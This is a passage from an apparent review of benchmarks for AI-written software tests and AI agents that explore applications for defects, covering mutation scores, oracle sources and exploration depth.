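Many suites were also too small. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, and larger suites tended to score higher across the benchmark. Size hardly mattered in the study by Zhao and colleagues, but the models there wrote suites for single methods, where roughly ten tests may be enough. An application has hundreds of separate behaviours, and each test can check only a few.

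A rough calculation shows how much suite size affects the score. A randomly chosen half of the reference tests would kill half of the mutants that fail only one reference test and at least three quarters of the others, or about 57% to 64% of all mutants. A random fifth of the tests would kill about 24% to 42%. Sol's suites were about that size, and its score of 37.7% is within that range.

Opus wrote only 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contain but missed 44.5% of the mutants, so size doesn't explain its result. Some of its tests probably repeated one another or checked too little. Others may have checked real requirements that no mutant broke, which would not be a fault in the tests. The researchers built the mutants around the reference tests, so those tests have an advantage no other suite can have.

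Writing more tests doesn't help when the task is narrow. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 90 tasks in which an agent writes tests for one described workflow, such as exporting documents and importing them again. Every test must pass at first and fail once the graders remove the relevant code, and another model checks that the tests cover the required cases. Models that wrote many tests did not score higher, partly because a single unrelated test makes the whole submission fail.

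Extra reasoning did help in TestSuiteBench. Raising Sol's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its score from 31.3% to 46.5% and its cost per application from $0.45 to $2.40. Combining agents helped less. The suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini together killed 59% of all mutants, compared with 54% for Opus alone. The other 41% survived all three suites, so the agents evidently miss many of the same faults.

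Some agents also built tools to check their tests. The researchers found signs that Opus had tried to write its own version of the program for 149 of the 165 applications, and its own mutants for 33. Sol tried to write its own version only four times and never tried to make mutants. This may be one reason for Opus's higher score, but the agents differ in too many other ways for us to be sure.

### SWE-Mutation: harder mutants for existing projects

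Earlier benchmarks measured the strength of AI-written tests, but on smaller tasks, such as the single files in TestGenEval. The *TestGenEval Leaderboard* lists coverage and mutation scores but ranks models by pass@1, which measures success on a single attempt.

*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 800 tasks from real repositories, 500 in Python and 300 in nine other languages. The agent receives the buggy code and a description of the bug, then either writes a test suite from scratch or improves an existing one. The benchmark includes 2,636 mutants, each a faulty variation on the developers' repair.

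An AI agent made these mutants by imitating mistakes that people and models make, such as changing a default setting, mishandling a boundary or letting data from one call affect the next. Each mutant had to fail at least one of the tests that had exposed the original bug. The researchers then had a model write ten test suites per task and selected mutants that more than three of those suites had missed. Because this selection makes the benchmark deliberately difficult, its scores don't estimate how many ordinary bugs a suite would catch.

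Sun and colleagues report three measures. The first is the share of suites that run without formatting or compilation errors. The verified reproduction rate is the share of suites that fail on the buggy program and pass on the repaired one, so it combines validity with finding the known bug. The relative detection rate measures strength:

- Relative detection rate = mutants that only the new suite kills ÷ mutants that the existing suite misses.

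When the agent starts from scratch, there is no existing suite, so this is just the mutation score. The table shows the results for that task on the 500 Python problems, with all models running in the Claude Code harness.

| Model | Suites that run | Verified reproduction rate | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | 40.4% | 71.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 83.6% | 19.2% | 45.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.2% | 25.4% | 42.1% |
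| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.0% | 20.4% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 95.4% | 28.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 95.2% | 26.8% | 33.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 65.6% | 19.2% | 28.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 killed 72% of the mutants, although only 40% of its suites met the stricter standard. One possible reason is that a suite can miss the original bug and still catch a variation on it. Another is that the published formula for detection doesn't remove tests that fail on the repaired program, so a suite that wrongly rejects the repair could be counted as killing mutants. The filter in TestSuiteBench prevents this.

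The way researchers make mutants can change the result substantially. In a simpler harness, Sonnet 4.5 killed 75.4% of mutants made by fixed rules and 63.7% of agent-made ones, while Sonnet 3.7 killed 73.3% and 37.5%. The gap between the models was about 2 points on the easier, rule-based mutants and 26 points on the harder, agent-made ones. Mutation scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared, even if they have the same name.

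Sun and colleagues also argue that their mutants are more realistic, since 70% of them failed the tests that had exposed the real bug, compared with 39% of the rule-based mutants. This is weak evidence, because failing at least one of those tests was a condition for entering the benchmark.

One of their cases shows how good testing habits can hide a fault. In the web framework Django, a form can contain several checkboxes that share one set of display settings. In one mutant, ticking a checkbox can change the shared settings, so later checkboxes appear ticked too. Qwen3-Coder's test gave each checkbox a fresh copy of the settings, a form of isolation programmers often recommend, and this prevented the fault from appearing. Sonnet 4.5 tested a form with four checkboxes, as a real application might, and caught the fault.

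### Can agents build software they cannot verify?

Egashira and colleagues conclude from TestSuiteBench that agents can build software they cannot verify. The agents' programs passed 82% of the reference tests on average, but the best agent's test suites killed only 55.5% of the mutants.

These percentages are on different scales. A typical mutant of ast-grep fails one of its 863 reference tests, so an agent that built that faulty program would score 99.9% for building. If the agent's test suite misses the same fault, it loses one of 69 mutants, or 1.4 points. Small mistakes therefore lower the testing score far more than the building score. Even at Astra's building score of 92.7%, a program with 679 reference tests would fail about 50 of them. It's hard to say whether 55.5% is low, because there are no scores for professional testers working from the same specifications.

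"Cannot" is also too strong a word for results at default settings. Sol gained almost nine points when it reasoned for longer, and Opus used an average of only 37 minutes of its six-hour limit. Newer models may also do better. When Scale Labs first published its test-writing results, the leading models solved fewer than 45% of the tasks. Opus 5 has since reached 62.2% and Fable 5.1 67.0%, although GPT-6 Astra is at 50.7%.

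Because of the specifications, the scores are probably higher than they would be in everyday work. When the researchers replaced the specification with the developers' documentation for 30 applications, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Part of this drop doesn't reflect Sol's ability, since nobody can test a requirement that the documentation doesn't mention. But developers often work from incomplete documentation.

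It's less clear which way the mutants bias the result. Each mutant breaks one requirement and leaves almost everything else intact, whereas many real bugs disrupt several features and are easier to notice. The mutants also don't represent real bugs that involve interactions between requirements. The researchers removed the most artificial mutants, such as versions of a program that failed only for the exact website names used in the reference test.

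The comparison also doesn't show whether an agent's tests catch that agent's own mistakes, which is the most direct question. The researchers ran the agents' programs only on the reference tests, and the agents' tests only on the reference program and its mutants.

Sion and April came closer, but on a much smaller scale. Their builder wrote correct programs in all 15 runs, and its own tests caught 85.1% of 46 faults that the researchers later inserted. Tests by the second copy of the same model caught 95.4%. One service used a token to prevent duplicate payments. The builder correctly tied the token to the user rather than the login session, but never tested this. The second copy sometimes did, so the model could write at least some of the missing tests. A fresh start may have helped, but the second copy also did extra work and saw some mutants that its first tests had missed, so the experiment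 can't separate these causes.

On larger tasks, agents often fail to notice faults in their own code. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) had ten agents develop 73 software features in stages, without telling them whether earlier stages had worked. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the new feature passed the researchers' hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% when the agent's last tests had failed. The agents' own tests were thus a poor guide to whether the code worked. Earlier mistakes were part of the problem, since a passing self-test was much less reliable after a failed stage than after a successful one.

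The researchers examined 60 cases in which an agent had checked every listed requirement, seen its tests pass, and still failed the hidden tests. The specification stated the behaviour the agent got wrong in 34 cases and implied it in another 12, so the failures cannot simply be blamed on unfair hidden tests. The remaining 14 depended on the existing code. The agents were also unreliable builders, as only about half of all stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour.

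Writing more tests would not fix all such failures. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 incorrect programs for finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures respond to loads. In 71 cases, the program shared an error or untested assumption with the calculations the agent used to check it. The faulty program would still have passed if the agent had added many more tests based on that error or assumption.

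## How a tester knows that a result is wrong

A computer can run a program on thousands of new inputs in a few minutes. Working out what the program should have done with each one is much harder, and takes more than extra computing power. In their 2014 survey of the research, Earl Barr and colleagues call this the oracle problem. It matters especially for AI testers, because a language model can write a plausible expected result for any input, even when there is no good basis for it.

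In the string comparison bug from Apache Commons Lang (Lang-14 in Defects4J), the faulty method returned false for a string and a StringBuilder with the same characters. It used Java's `equals`, which returns true for an ordinary string only if the other text is also an ordinary string. The result looks reasonable to anyone who knows how `equals` works. To recognise the mistake, a tester has to know that this method should compare only the characters.

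### Where expected results come from

Testers can get their expected results from several places, and each leaves some faults undetected.

| Source of the oracle | What it can catch | What it misses | Would it catch Lang-14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Behaviour that contradicts a stated requirement | Anything the specification leaves out or gets wrong | Yes, if it requires a comparison of characters only |
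| Earlier version | Behaviour that has changed | Faults the earlier version already had | Only if the earlier version was right |
| Later fix | The fault that developers repaired | Every other fault | Yes, but only after the repair |
| General property | Any result that breaks the rule | Wrong results that obey the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Second implementation | Any disagreement between the two | Mistakes that both share | Yes, if the other one compares characters |
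| Common sense | Crashes and absurd results | Wrong results that look plausible | Doubtful |

Some properties reveal a bug that others miss. Swapping the two texts in a comparison should not change the answer, and the faulty method passes this check because it returns false in both orders. Converting both texts to ordinary strings first should not change the answer either, but the faulty method's answer changes from false to true. Testers can check such properties without knowing the expected result for each input, which makes them useful for large bug hunts.

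Comparing results with an earlier version or a second implementation also works on any input, but it can raise false alarms. An earlier version gives different results wherever someone deliberately changed the program's behavior, so somebody has to separate the improvements from the faults. When two implementations give different results, at least one is wrong, but the tester still has to find out which. If both are based on the same misunderstanding, they will give the same wrong answer, as happened in the finite element programs that shared an error with the agent's own checks.

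### Tests written from faulty code

A model that reads only the source code has little besides that code and common sense to judge whether a result is wrong. In the Lang-14 example from Zhao and colleagues, the model that read the faulty method treated the method's wrong result as correct.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. The researchers had eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, write tests for 470 small Python tasks. Each task had a description, a correct program and a faulty program that one of the models had written while attempting it. The researchers varied which of these the model could read. The table gives the average over their three sets of tasks. A test counted as catching the bug only if it passed on the correct program.

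| What the model read | Validity rate | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| Description only | 72% | 69% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 64% |
| Description and faulty code | 47% | 63% |
| Faulty code only | 47% | 42% |

Models that read only the faulty code caught 42% of the bugs in it, compared with 64% for models that read only the correct code. Models that read a description along with the faulty code caught 63%, but more than half of their tests were still wrong, so a developer would have to sort through many false alarms. Models that read only the description caught more bugs, and a smaller share of their tests were wrong, than models that read both. If a developer has a good description and doubts the code, it may be better not to show the model the code.

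Most of the invalid tests had a bad oracle, meaning that the expected result was wrong. For one of the three task sets, this was the error in 94.8% to 99.3% of GPT-4's invalid tests under four of the five prompts, and the rest had a wrong input. Under the fifth prompt, which had only faulty code, the two kinds of error were about equally common.

Copying the faulty behaviour explains only some of the wrong tests. When models wrote tests from faulty code alone, about 47% of the tests passed on the correct program and 35% passed on the faulty one. At least 18% therefore passed on neither, so the models had also misjudged what the faulty code did.

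There is less evidence from real projects. Huang and colleagues tested models on 993 bugs from two collections of Python projects, but for most of the bugs, no model wrote a valid test. They kept the 41 tasks for which models had written some valid tests, and compared prompts containing only correct code with prompts containing only faulty code. On average, models caught 13.5% of the bugs when given correct code and 7.1% when given faulty code.

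This fall of nearly half depends on a strict rule that counts a suite only if all its tests are valid. When the researchers instead counted every valid test, the figures were 35.3% and 31.0%. A few models also account for much of the average fall under the strict rule. Five of the eleven models scored the same with both kinds of code, while GPT-4-turbo dropped from 29.3% to 4.9%.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But the models in the study that wrote more correct code were not clearly less affected by faulty code, so better programming ability didn't seem to protect them. The Lang-14 tests also come from a more recent generation of models. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Hossain and others in which documentation helped models work out what potentially faulty code should do. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that descriptions helped.

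### Using a known repair as the oracle

Researchers who want to grade tests for real bugs can avoid much of the oracle problem by choosing bugs that developers have already repaired. The repaired program then shows which result was right. This is how *SWT-Bench* (2024) scores tests written from bug reports. It reuses the tasks of SWE-bench but asks for a test instead of a repair. Grading takes four steps:

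1. The agent receives the bug report and the project's code from before the repair.
2. It writes one or more tests.
3. The grader runs them on the unrepaired code, where at least one must fail.
4. The grader applies the developers' repair, which the agent has not seen, and runs the tests again. Now all of them must pass.

Suppose Lang-14 were one of the tasks. Four possible tests would fare as follows.

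| Test | Before the repair | After the repair | What the test did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares "abc" as a string and as a StringBuilder, expects true | Fails | Passes | Reproduced the bug |
| Compares the same texts, expects false | Passes | Fails | Accepted the bug as correct |
| Compares two ordinary strings, expects true | Passes | Passes | Missed the bug |
| Misspells the name of the method | Fails | Fails | Never ran the method |

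Only the first test succeeds. The last one shows why a failure before the repair isn't enough, since a broken test fails too.

The benchmark's second measure, which Mündler (2024) calls coverage increase in slides on *SWT-Bench*, is how much the new tests add to the coverage of the lines that the repair changed. The test with two ordinary strings would score well because it runs the faulty comparison. A high coverage increase with a low success rate therefore suggests that an agent finds the right part of the program but chooses the wrong input or expects the wrong result.

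The full benchmark has 1,983 tasks, and a smaller version called Lite has 276. In 2024, agents built to repair code, with only minor changes, did better than the other methods tested, including those designed to write tests. The researchers also used the agents' tests to filter the agents' own repairs, keeping a repair only if it made a previously failing test pass. This doubled the precision, so a repair that was kept was twice as likely to be correct. The filter produced no new correct repairs, and it could discard a good repair if the agent's test was bad.

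Scores have since risen a lot. In September 2025, LogicStar's *SWT-Bench Verified* (2025) reported 84% for the company's own system on a version of the benchmark with human-checked tasks. LogicStar helped develop the benchmark. The bug reports and repairs are also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Even so, a score this high leaves little room to distinguish newer systems. It also applies only to reproducing reported bugs, which is easier than finding new ones.

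### Tests for code that has changed on purpose

Developers also change programs deliberately, after which the old behaviour is no longer correct. They then have to correct tests that still expect it and add tests for the new behaviour. Running a test on two versions also works here, except that the old version need not contain a bug.

*TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) draws its tasks from the histories of open-source Java projects. In 746 of them an agent writes new tests, and in 509 it updates old ones. When writing new tests, the agent sees the new code and a list of the methods that changed. Its tests must pass on the new code and fail on the old code.

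One change was to a method in jcasbin, an access-control library. The method checks whether a rule contains a call to `eval`. The old version recognised the call only if it was the whole rule, while the new version finds it anywhere in the rule. A test that tries only `eval(test)` passes on both versions. The benchmark counts such a test as redundant because it would not detect a return to the old behaviour, though it might still be a useful regression test for something else.

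The best agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each succeeded 77.5% of the time, and 19.9% of each agent's results were redundant. Fewer than 3% failed to compile or run correctly. These agents could nearly always write a passing test, so their main weakness was checking something that hadn't changed. The same two models scored lower in SWE-Agent, an academic research harness, at 66.1% and 68.6%, mostly because it often failed to deliver a usable test.

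The success rate may slightly overstate how well the agents did. A test that does not compile on the old code counts as failing there, so if a change adds a new method, any test that calls the method counts as failing on the old code, even if it never checks the result. The rule is weaker still in the update tasks, where the best agents succeeded about 74% to 75% of the time. The old test is already known to fail, so an updated test only has to pass on the new code, which an agent could achieve by deleting the assertion.

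Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the coverage and mutation scores of the agent's tests and compared them with those of the developers' tests for the same methods. The comparison includes only cases where the agent's test passed.

| Agent and task | Coverage, agent | Coverage, developers | Mutation score, agent | Mutation score, developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, new tests | 76.8% | 80.8% | 56.6% | 54.2% |
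| Gemini CLI, new tests | 75.1% | 80.8% | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| Claude Code, updated tests | 79.4% | 80.0% | 44.6% | 46.2% |
| Gemini CLI, updated tests | 79.1% | 80.0% | 44.9% | 46.4% |

On this evidence, the agents' passing tests are about as strong as the developers'. Leaving out the failures favors the agents, though. The mutants were also limited to lines that the change had added or modified, with at most ten per file, and only about half of the updated tests had any mutants. The researchers scored each test alone, but a developer may have left out a case because another test in the project already covered it.

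Success on new tests also declined gradually from older code changes to recent ones. The models may have seen some of the older tests in training, or recent changes may be harder to test. When the researchers counted every task costing more than $1 as a failure, the two agents that used Claude Opus 4.7 lost the most. Their success rate per test method on new tests fell from 70.6% to 44.2% for Claude Code and from 59.5% to 18.8% for SWE-Agent. The agents that used Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less, falling from 71.3% to 69.8% for Gemini CLI and from 63.5% to 59.1% for SWE-Agent. Nobody had told the agents to stay under $1, so they might do better if given the limit.

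### Finding the tests that need attention

TestEvo-Bench specifies which tests the agent must write or update, but developers usually have to work that out themselves. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEBench, a benchmark for this problem. The agent receives an entire Java project in which the code has changed but the tests have not. It must update the tests that need it and add new ones where necessary. The 314 tasks come from ten projects, and the answer key is what the developers did to the tests in the same commit (a saved set of changes).

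The benchmark distinguishes tests that now fail (breaking), tests that still pass but do not properly check the new behaviour (stale), and tests that nobody has written (missing). All three occur in one change to jsoup, a library that reads and formats web pages. The developers changed when the library puts an element on a new line. Three tests failed because they expected the old layout. Another test was stale because it removed all line breaks before comparing the text, so it passed whatever the layout was. The developers made that test compare the formatted text directly and added the missing test for the changed rule.

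Shang and colleagues tried seven combinations of harness and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 Codex. They scored how well each agent's choice of tests matched the developers' using F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. All seven scored between 45.7% and 49.4%. The average was 59.9% for breaking tests, 52.9% for missing tests and 35.8% for stale tests.

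Stale tests are hard to find because they don't fail. In the jsoup task, all three agents that the researchers examined closely repaired the broken tests but left the stale one unchanged. Codex CLI discovered two of the broken tests only when it ran the full test suite, which suggests that it was reacting to failures rather than working out which tests the change would affect. Shang and colleagues conclude that this cycle of running tests and fixing failures cannot deal with stale tests.

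But the agents' instructions may have encouraged the cycle. Agents were told to stop once the relevant tests passed and adequately covered the changed code, and a stale test can meet both conditions. An agent told to look for passing tests that no longer check enough might find more of them.

A simple program that searched for tests calling the changed code found 59.1% of the stale tests, while the agents found 42.2% on average. But only 2.0% of the tests the program selected across the benchmark were correct, and it produced more than 39,000 false positives. An agent could perhaps start from the program's list and read the candidates, though the list would still lack about four in ten of the stale tests.

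The scores also depend on treating the developers' choices as correct. Developers may overlook a stale test, or improve one test when improving another would have worked just as well. When developers changed a single test method, the agents changed about 3.6 on average, and precision was only 13.6%. Some of those extra edits were probably unnecessary, but others may have been improvements that the developers hadn't made.

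The same difficulty affects TEBench's score for the quality of the updates. The agents earned between 87.7% and 99.2% of the available points for tests that compile and run, but the wording of their changes overlapped with the developers' by only 48% to 54%. Two tests can check the same thing in different words, so a low overlap is weak evidence of a bad test. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure can penalise an equivalent update.

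### Scoring without a reference test

*TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model's tests pass on the current program and how much they improve coverage and mutation score, rather than comparing them with the developers' tests. The benchmark has 1,539 tasks in Python, Java and Go, in which a model must create, repair or update a test file. To make the repair tasks, the researchers damaged working tests, for example by removing their assertions. For the update tasks, they paired an older version of the test file with the current code.

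GPT-5 did best, with a pass rate of 42.4% after up to three attempts and 30.7% after one. On average, its changes raised coverage by 20.8 percentage points and the mutation score by 11.7. The open model GPT-OSS-120B came second with a pass rate of 32.8%, and the other four models had pass rates below 19%. The programming language made a large difference. GPT-5's pass rate was 67.8% in Go, 29.3% in Java and 20.4% in Python.

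These rates are much lower than those in TestEvo-Bench, but the models were older and worked under tighter limits. They saw only the code file and its test file, could not explore the project or run anything themselves, and received only error messages between attempts. The two benchmarks therefore don't show that creating and repairing test files is harder than following a code change.

This scoring method accepts any test that passes on the current program, however much the test differs from the developers' version. But it also treats the current program as the oracle, so a test that exposes a real bug lowers the pass rate. TAM-Eval therefore measures how well a system maintains regression tests and provides little evidence of how well it finds bugs.

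### Correct tests that the scoring rejects

A known repair gives SWT-Bench a much better oracle, but only for the reported bug. LogicStar points out that researchers can turn any code-repair benchmark with known solutions into a test-writing benchmark in the same way. Because this method needs a repair, the tasks include only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and considered worth fixing.

An agent can even lose credit for finding an additional bug. Suppose it writes one test for the reported bug and another that exposes an unknown bug in the same project. The developers' repair fixes only the reported bug, so the second test still fails afterwards. Because all the tests must pass after the repair, the whole submission fails, although it would have succeeded with the first test alone.

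A correct test can also fail because the developers chose a different solution. Suppose a shop receives a report that its shipping function charges 5 for an order with a negative total. The report doesn't specify what the function should do instead. The developers change the function to reject such orders with an error message, but an agent that read the report might reasonably write a test that expects a charge of 0. That test fails both before and after the repair, just like a test with a misspelled name.

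VerifierBench suggests that this could be common when a task allows several good solutions, since the checks that models wrote there rejected many correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified should have fewer such cases because people screened out vague reports. Researchers could reduce them further by running each test on several acceptable repairs, or by having a developer read the tests that fail on both versions. The developer could also find previously unknown bugs this way, but for those there would be no repair to consult when deciding what the program should have done.

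## Depth of exploration: reaching, triggering and recognising a defect

A developer who asks an AI agent to look for bugs in a running application usually doesn't know where they are. To report one, the agent has to reach the right part of the application, trigger the fault by doing whatever makes it show, and recognise that the result is wrong. One of the applications in GUITAR-Bench has a Roman numeral converter that turns 421 into CDXX, which is 420. An agent reaches this defect by opening the converter and triggers it by converting 421. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that did both but didn't recognise the error, noted that the converter "works normally" and moved on.

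Reaching and triggering a defect are problems of exploration. Recognising one is the oracle problem again, and here the agent can rely only on the screen and its common sense. Measuring the three steps separately is useful because an agent that doesn't notice a wrong numeral won't do much better with more time to explore.

### Five kinds of depth

People use "deep" exploration to mean at least five things, and an agent can be good at one and bad at another.

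| Kind of depth | What it measures | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of screens | How much of the interface the agent has seen | In a recipe app, one option in one settings dialog appears as garbled squares |
| Navigation depth | How many interactions lead from the entry page to the defective element | A button does nothing, on a page that takes five clicks to open |
| Rare states | How unusual the application's data or settings have to be | A fault affects merging code on GitLab, but the installation is new and has no users or projects |
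| Triggering sequence | How many actions it takes to make the fault show | A Create button turns grey, but only while there is text in the search box |
| Symptom distance | Whether the fault shows where the agent triggers it or only on a later screen | A new storage folder appears correctly in the list, but the log on the home page gives the wrong name |

The Create button comes from GUITAR-Bench. An agent triggers the fault only by typing in the search box and then trying to create an item, which few people would think to do in that order. Six of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested never found a defect of this type. In 92% of the runs where they reached such a defect but missed it, they had not triggered it.

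One bug can be deep in several ways. The Focalboard bug described earlier, for instance, takes a long sequence of steps to trigger, and its symptom appears far from the trigger.

Breadth also depends on what counts as a new screen. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (2026) describes tools that treat pages with the same functionality as a single state, so that a shop's thousand product pages aren't counted as a thousand new screens. Grouping pages saves time, but a tool that groups them too coarsely could skip the one sold-out product whose page is broken.

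An agent can also see many states without getting far. *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* (2026) compared models on video game quests, where some things to test appear only after the player has advanced the story. GPT-5 covered fewer game states than GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but it covered more of the targets the researchers had chosen in advance.

### How GUITAR-Bench works

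GUITAR-Bench has 20 web applications with 95 known defects. Ten of the applications are open-source projects and ten are AI-generated imitations of commercial products such as Gmail and Notion. The agent works from screenshots and can take up to 300 actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. Its only instructions are to explore the application and report any defects.

Wang and colleagues made the defects in five steps:

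1. They collected 3,595 candidate bug fixes from 22 open-source projects and had an AI model distil them into 26 patterns, such as a button whose click has no effect.
2. A crawler (a program that clicks through an application automatically) recorded a path to every element it could reach.
3. A model edited the application's code to introduce one of the patterns at one of these elements. It also described the correct behaviour and the expected symptom, and wrote a script to reproduce it.
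4. A program replayed the script on the original and the altered application, and another model compared the screenshots. The defect stayed only if the symptom was visible in the altered version.
5. People checked the remaining 103 defects by hand, and 95 passed.

Of the 95 defects, 39 are display defects, such as missing text or overlapping elements, and 56 are interaction defects, which appear only when someone interacts with the software. The mix of defect types closely matches that of the real bug fixes.

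The replay gives the benchmark a reliable answer key, but it also affects which defects the benchmark includes. Each symptom had to be clear enough for a model to point out in a pair of screenshots. The crawler only clicked, so the benchmark is probably missing defects on pages that open only after a form is filled in correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the faulty code, which may give other Claude models some advantage in spotting it.

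### From 95 defects to 69 reports

The best agent was Claude Code running Opus 5.5. Wang and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 in their own simple harness, which shows the model its last three screenshots, its notes and a list of the pages it has visited. Claude Code adds its own planning and memory.

| Stage | Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Opus 5.5 in the simple harness |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the applications | 95 | 95 |
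| Reached | 90 | 79 |
| Triggered | 79 | about 65 |
| Reported | 69 | 40 |

Claude Code reached 94.7% of the defects, triggered 87.8% of those it reached and recognised 87.3% of those it triggered. Multiplying these three rates gives its recall, 72.6%. Of the 26 defects it missed, it never reached 5, reached 11 without triggering them, and triggered 10 without reporting them.

In the simple harness, recall was 42.1%. The agent triggered about four in five of the defects it reached, a little below Claude Code's rate, but it recognised only 61.5% of those it triggered. With Claude Code's recognition rate, it would have reported about 57 defects instead of 40. Recognition therefore accounts for more than half of the 29-defect gap with Claude Code.

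Agents often explained the defects they saw as normal behaviour. In one application, the dialog for creating an item stays open after the user creates one. An agent noticed this and assumed the developers wanted users to be able to create several items in a row. Another agent clicked on a contact called Alex John, landed in a chat with Taylor, and typed "Hello Taylor!"

### Coverage and recall

Wang and colleagues also measured coverage, which here means the share of interface elements that ever appeared on the agent's screen.

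| Agent | Coverage | Defects reached | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 80.0% | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Simple harness, Opus 5.5 | 68.6% | 83.2% | 42.1% |
| Simple harness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.1% | 82.1% | 27.4% |
| Simple harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.0% | 87.4% | 25.3% |
| Simple harness, GLM-5.3-Flash | 61.3% | 78.9% | 18.9% |
| Simple harness, Qwen3.7-Plus | 52.8% | 74.7% | 13.7% |
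| Simple harness, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 58.9% | 71.6% | 6.3% |

Gemini saw more of the interface than DeepSeek but had slightly lower recall. The difference is only two defects and could easily be chance, since GLM-5.3-Flash's recall ranged from 18.9% to 31.6% when Wang and colleagues ran it four times. The comparison with Opus is clearer, because in the same harness Gemini saw more of the interface than Opus but reported 24 defects to Opus's 40.

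### Navigation depth and symptom distance

Navigation depth made little difference to the share of defects that most agents reported. Wang and colleagues call a defect deep if it takes at least three interactions to reach. Claude Code with Opus reported 17 of the 23 deep defects (73.9%) and 52 of the 72 shallow ones (72.2%). Most of the other agents also reported about the same share of each. The main exception was GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code, which reported 21 of the 72 shallow defects but only one of the 23 deep ones.

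This doesn't show that depth is unimportant in general. Three clicks is not very deep. Also, 21 of the 23 deep defects are in the imitation products, which have about a third as much code as the open-source projects. If the imitation products are easier to test for other reasons, that could hide an effect of depth.

Symptom distance seemed to matter more. Claude Code with Opus reported 65 of the 87 near defects (74.7%) but only 4 of the 8 far ones. Far defects are probably harder to catch because an agent has to remember what it did on an earlier screen and check the later screen against it, as with the wrong name in the log.

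But eight defects are very few. If eight of the 95 were picked at random, there would be about a 14% chance that Claude Code had missed at least four of them. Wang and colleagues write that far defects were the hardest for every agent, but GLM-5.3-Flash in the simple harness found a larger share of the far defects (2 of 8, or 25.0%) than of the near ones (16 of 87, or 18.4%). The result for far defects is plausible but needs a larger test.

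### More actions and better harnesses

Wang and colleagues let some agents run for 500 actions to see whether they needed more time. Coverage rose quickly over the first 150 actions, then slowed and ended at similar levels for all of these agents, but their recall still differed widely. Claude Code with Opus found 37.9% of the defects in its first 100 actions, nearly as many as Opus found in 300 with the simple harness. Between 300 and 500 actions, Claude Code gained 3.2 percentage points and the simple harness gained 10.5. Claude Code's lead is therefore somewhat larger at a limit of 300 actions than at 500.

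A suitable limit also depends on the application. *SEE* (2026) presents a system that explores apps to collect training examples for other agents. In the workplace app DingTalk, the system needed about 60 steps to find 20% of the core functions listed in the official documentation, and about 400 steps to find 80%. Random exploration often never got that far. The applications in GUITAR-Bench have between 51 and 429 elements that could contain a defect, but the agent has 300 actions in each.

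Starting again from the beginning also uncovers more defects. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 21.1% of the defects in an average run and 35.8% in four runs combined. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 24.7% and 45.3%. The later runs added less than the earlier ones, and both models still missed more than half of the defects after four runs.

All three models reached more defects in Claude Code than in the simple harness, but only Opus clearly reported more. Recall rose by 30.5 points for Opus and 4.3 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, and fell by 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The last two changes are small enough to be chance. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and Opus, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the two may work together unusually well.

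Using several models doesn't solve the problem either. The six agents in the simple harness found 53 different defects between them, fewer than Claude Code with Opus found alone. Only eight of these were defects that Claude Code had missed, and no agent found the remaining 18.

### GUITester and GUITestScape

Researchers had seen the same weakness in agents testing phone apps. In January, *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, with 143 tasks built around 26 real defects in 12 Android apps. The best existing agent tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, found the defect in 16.7% of tasks in a single attempt.

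Gao and colleagues identified two causes of the failures. Developers train these agents to complete tasks, so when a button doesn't work, an agent often looks for another way to reach its goal and never mentions the button. Agents also tend to attribute the problem to having clicked in the wrong place.

Training agents on tasks may also make them worse at exploring. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in simulated environments without giving them a task, and measured what share of the important places, objects and states they discovered within 100 steps. The small model Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after further training on tasks.

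Gao and colleagues tried to fix both habits by dividing the work among four models. In their system, also called GUITester, one model plans the route and adds small tests to it, such as submitting an empty form. A second operates the app, and a third stops it whenever something unexpected happens. A fourth decides whether the app or the agent was at fault. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B operating the app, this raised the success rate from 16.7% to 28.1%.

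GUITester helped most with defects that a single action triggers. With UI-TARS-72B operating the app, GUITester found 48.3% of these but only 17.9% of the defects that needed a sequence of actions. Longer triggering sequences therefore seem to be an obstacle even when an agent has help recognising defects.

*GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), first released in May, is a much larger successor. It has 508 defects, including display defects, from public bug reports on 61 Android apps, and it scores each step separately. The agent receives a task, such as opening the settings page, that takes it towards the affected part of the app but doesn't mention the defect. The benchmark therefore mostly doesn't measure how well agents decide what to test, and they should reach more defects than they would by exploring freely.

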